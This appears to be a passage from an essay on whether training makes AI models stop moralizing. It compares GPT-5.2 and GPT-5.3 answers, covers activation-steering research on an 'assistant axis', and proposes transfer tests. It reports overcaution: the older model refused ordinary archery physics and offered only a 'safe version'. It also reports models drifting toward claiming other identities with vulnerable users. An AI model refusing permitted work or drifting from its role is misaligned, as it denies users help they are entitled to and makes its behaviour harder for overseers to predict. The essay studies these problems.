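OpenAI tried to change its assistant's tone with GPT‑5.3 Instant, released in March 2026. Users had found that the previous model, GPT‑5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could answer safely or seemed preachy about sensitive topics. OpenAI said the new model refused less often and toned down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles".

To illustrate this, OpenAI showed both models' answers to a user who wants help calculating trajectories for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT‑5.2 offers to help with the physics but not with hitting a real target, because such calculations can make a weapon more effective. It then lists what it can do, gives the formulas, and asks whether the question is about a game, a story, physics or real archery, offering to continue with "a safe version" in any case. GPT‑5.3 agrees to help and asks about the bow, the arrow and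 the wind. It also works out an example in which an arrow would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, and adds that real arrows fly 200 to 350 metres.

The older answer is closer to a safety warning, like the advice about the coffee roaster, than to moralizing in the strict sense, because it never mentions right or wrong. But it treats the user as someone who might be planning to shoot at something, and people call that sort of suspicion preachy. Users who complain about preachiness may often mean caution, so a developer who acts on their complaints will probably change how much an assistant helps as well as how it sounds. Both changed here, since GPT‑5.3 offers to calculate launch angles and impact speeds for real distances, which GPT‑5.2 had declined to do. The comparison therefore can't show the effect of a change in tone alone.

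Another pair of answers reveals more about what the model learned. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT‑5.2's answer begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI presents GPT‑5.3's answer as an improvement because it skips this unnecessary reassurance. Yet the first sentence of GPT‑5.3's answer states that many people struggle with dating there, usually not because something is wrong with them. The answer later includes "You might not be the problem" and, near the end, "Not a personal failure."

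The answer no longer opens with the phrase, but it still assumes that the user blames herself. This is only one answer, and it concerns comfort rather than morality, but it is what we would expect if training had suppressed a phrase that users mocked without changing the underlying habit. GPT‑5.3's refusals also fit this explanation, since most of them still present the request as wrong. If the model had learned a general disapproval of moralizing, its refusals should have become less judgemental too, at least where the judgement was unnecessary.

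OpenAI acknowledges that tone needs more work and that answers in some languages, such as Japanese and Korean, can sound stilted. Languages other than English would make a good test of whether a model has learned to moralize less, because a model that has only learned to avoid certain English phrases may moralize just as much in Korean.

### A default character in activations

If training shapes a character as well as a set of phrases, the character should leave a trace in the model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, provides evidence that it does. They had three open models play 275 characters and computed a direction for each character. The main axis of variation among these directions ran from assistant-like characters, such as consultants and analysts, to much stranger ones, such as ghosts and hermits. The models' ordinary behaviour lay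 near the assistant end.

They then steered the models along this line. Pushing a model towards the assistant end made it more likely to stay helpful and harmless, while pushing it away made it more willing to claim to be someone else. Strong pushes away often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted away from the assistant end without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or wanted the model to reflect on its own nature. Limiting how far the activations could move along the line reduced harmful behaviour in such conversations.

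A similar line exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. Training as an assistant therefore seems to build partly on characters the model has already learned from human writing. Those characters come with their own manners; for example, a good consultant doesn't usually comment on a client's family life, but a coach might.

The axis measures how close a model is to its default character, but it doesn't show whether that character includes a reluctance to moralize. An experiment could test this by checking whether the model moralizes more as it drifts from its default character, for example in a long conversation with a distressed user. A clear increase would suggest that the reluctance is part of the character, while a smaller change would suggest that it consists of separate habits of wording.

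Training may change an assistant's moral tone only in some contexts. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *The Assistant Axis*, on which Lindsey also worked, because a model can have a stable default character while a particular lesson, such as not preaching, applies only to situations like those in training. It is also consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training carried over to new situations and another mostly didn't. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an assistant has stopped moralizing everywhere because it has stopped on the topics where users complained.

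### An evaluation or a list of phrases

Training could make an assistant less preachy by giving it a real evaluation of moralizing (operative disapproval) or merely by making certain phrases less likely (trained avoidance). The two may look the same on the topics used in training, but they should come apart elsewhere:

| Test | With an evaluation of moralizing | With suppressed phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
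| An unfamiliar topic, such as deleting a chatbot modelled on a dead relative | Unrequested sermons stay rare | Sermons return |
| An unfamiliar wording, such as "Plenty of people would ring her instead" | Rare, if it puts moral pressure on the user | As common as before |
| The user asks "Am I behaving badly?" | A direct moral answer | Possibly a vague one, without "should" |
| A request to help injure a child | The refusal can still condemn it | The refusal may lose its moral language |
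| Rating another assistant's sermon | A lower score for the moralizing | No consistent objection |

Researchers could measure the result for unfamiliar topics as a ratio:

transfer = (drop in moral remarks on new topics) / (drop on trained topics)

Suppose an assistant added moral remarks to 30 percent of its answers before training, and training reduced this to 3 percent on the topics it covered. Transfer is the drop on new topics divided by the drop on trained topics. It would be 25/27, or about 0.93, if the rate on new topics fell to 5 percent, but only 5/27, or about 0.19, if that rate fell to 25 percent.

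High transfer to new topics would be consistent with the assistant having learned to evaluate moralizing, but the assistant might instead have learned to keep every answer short. To distinguish the two, the test has to include remarks like the one about the doctor's note, which the assistant should keep. Low transfer is easier to interpret, because an evaluation of moralizing should also work on unfamiliar topics.

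An assistant may also combine the two possibilities, with a weak evaluation that works on topics like lying and diet, plus a few banned phrases. Training on explanations and stories seems more likely to produce an evaluation than training on ratings alone, because explanations and stories include the reason a remark is unwelcome. The results on blackmail and sabotage support this, but nobody appears to have run the comparison for moral tone.

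Training may not need to teach a model that listeners dislike preaching. If the base model already represents this, training could work by linking that representation to the assistant's own sentences. Researchers could test this in an open model that has both a base and an assistant version. They would find the direction for disapproval of moralizing in the base model, check that it is still present in the assistant, and subtract it from each while the model answers the dinner request. If training had made the link, subtracting the direction should bring back the remark about honesty in the assistant but make little difference to the base model.
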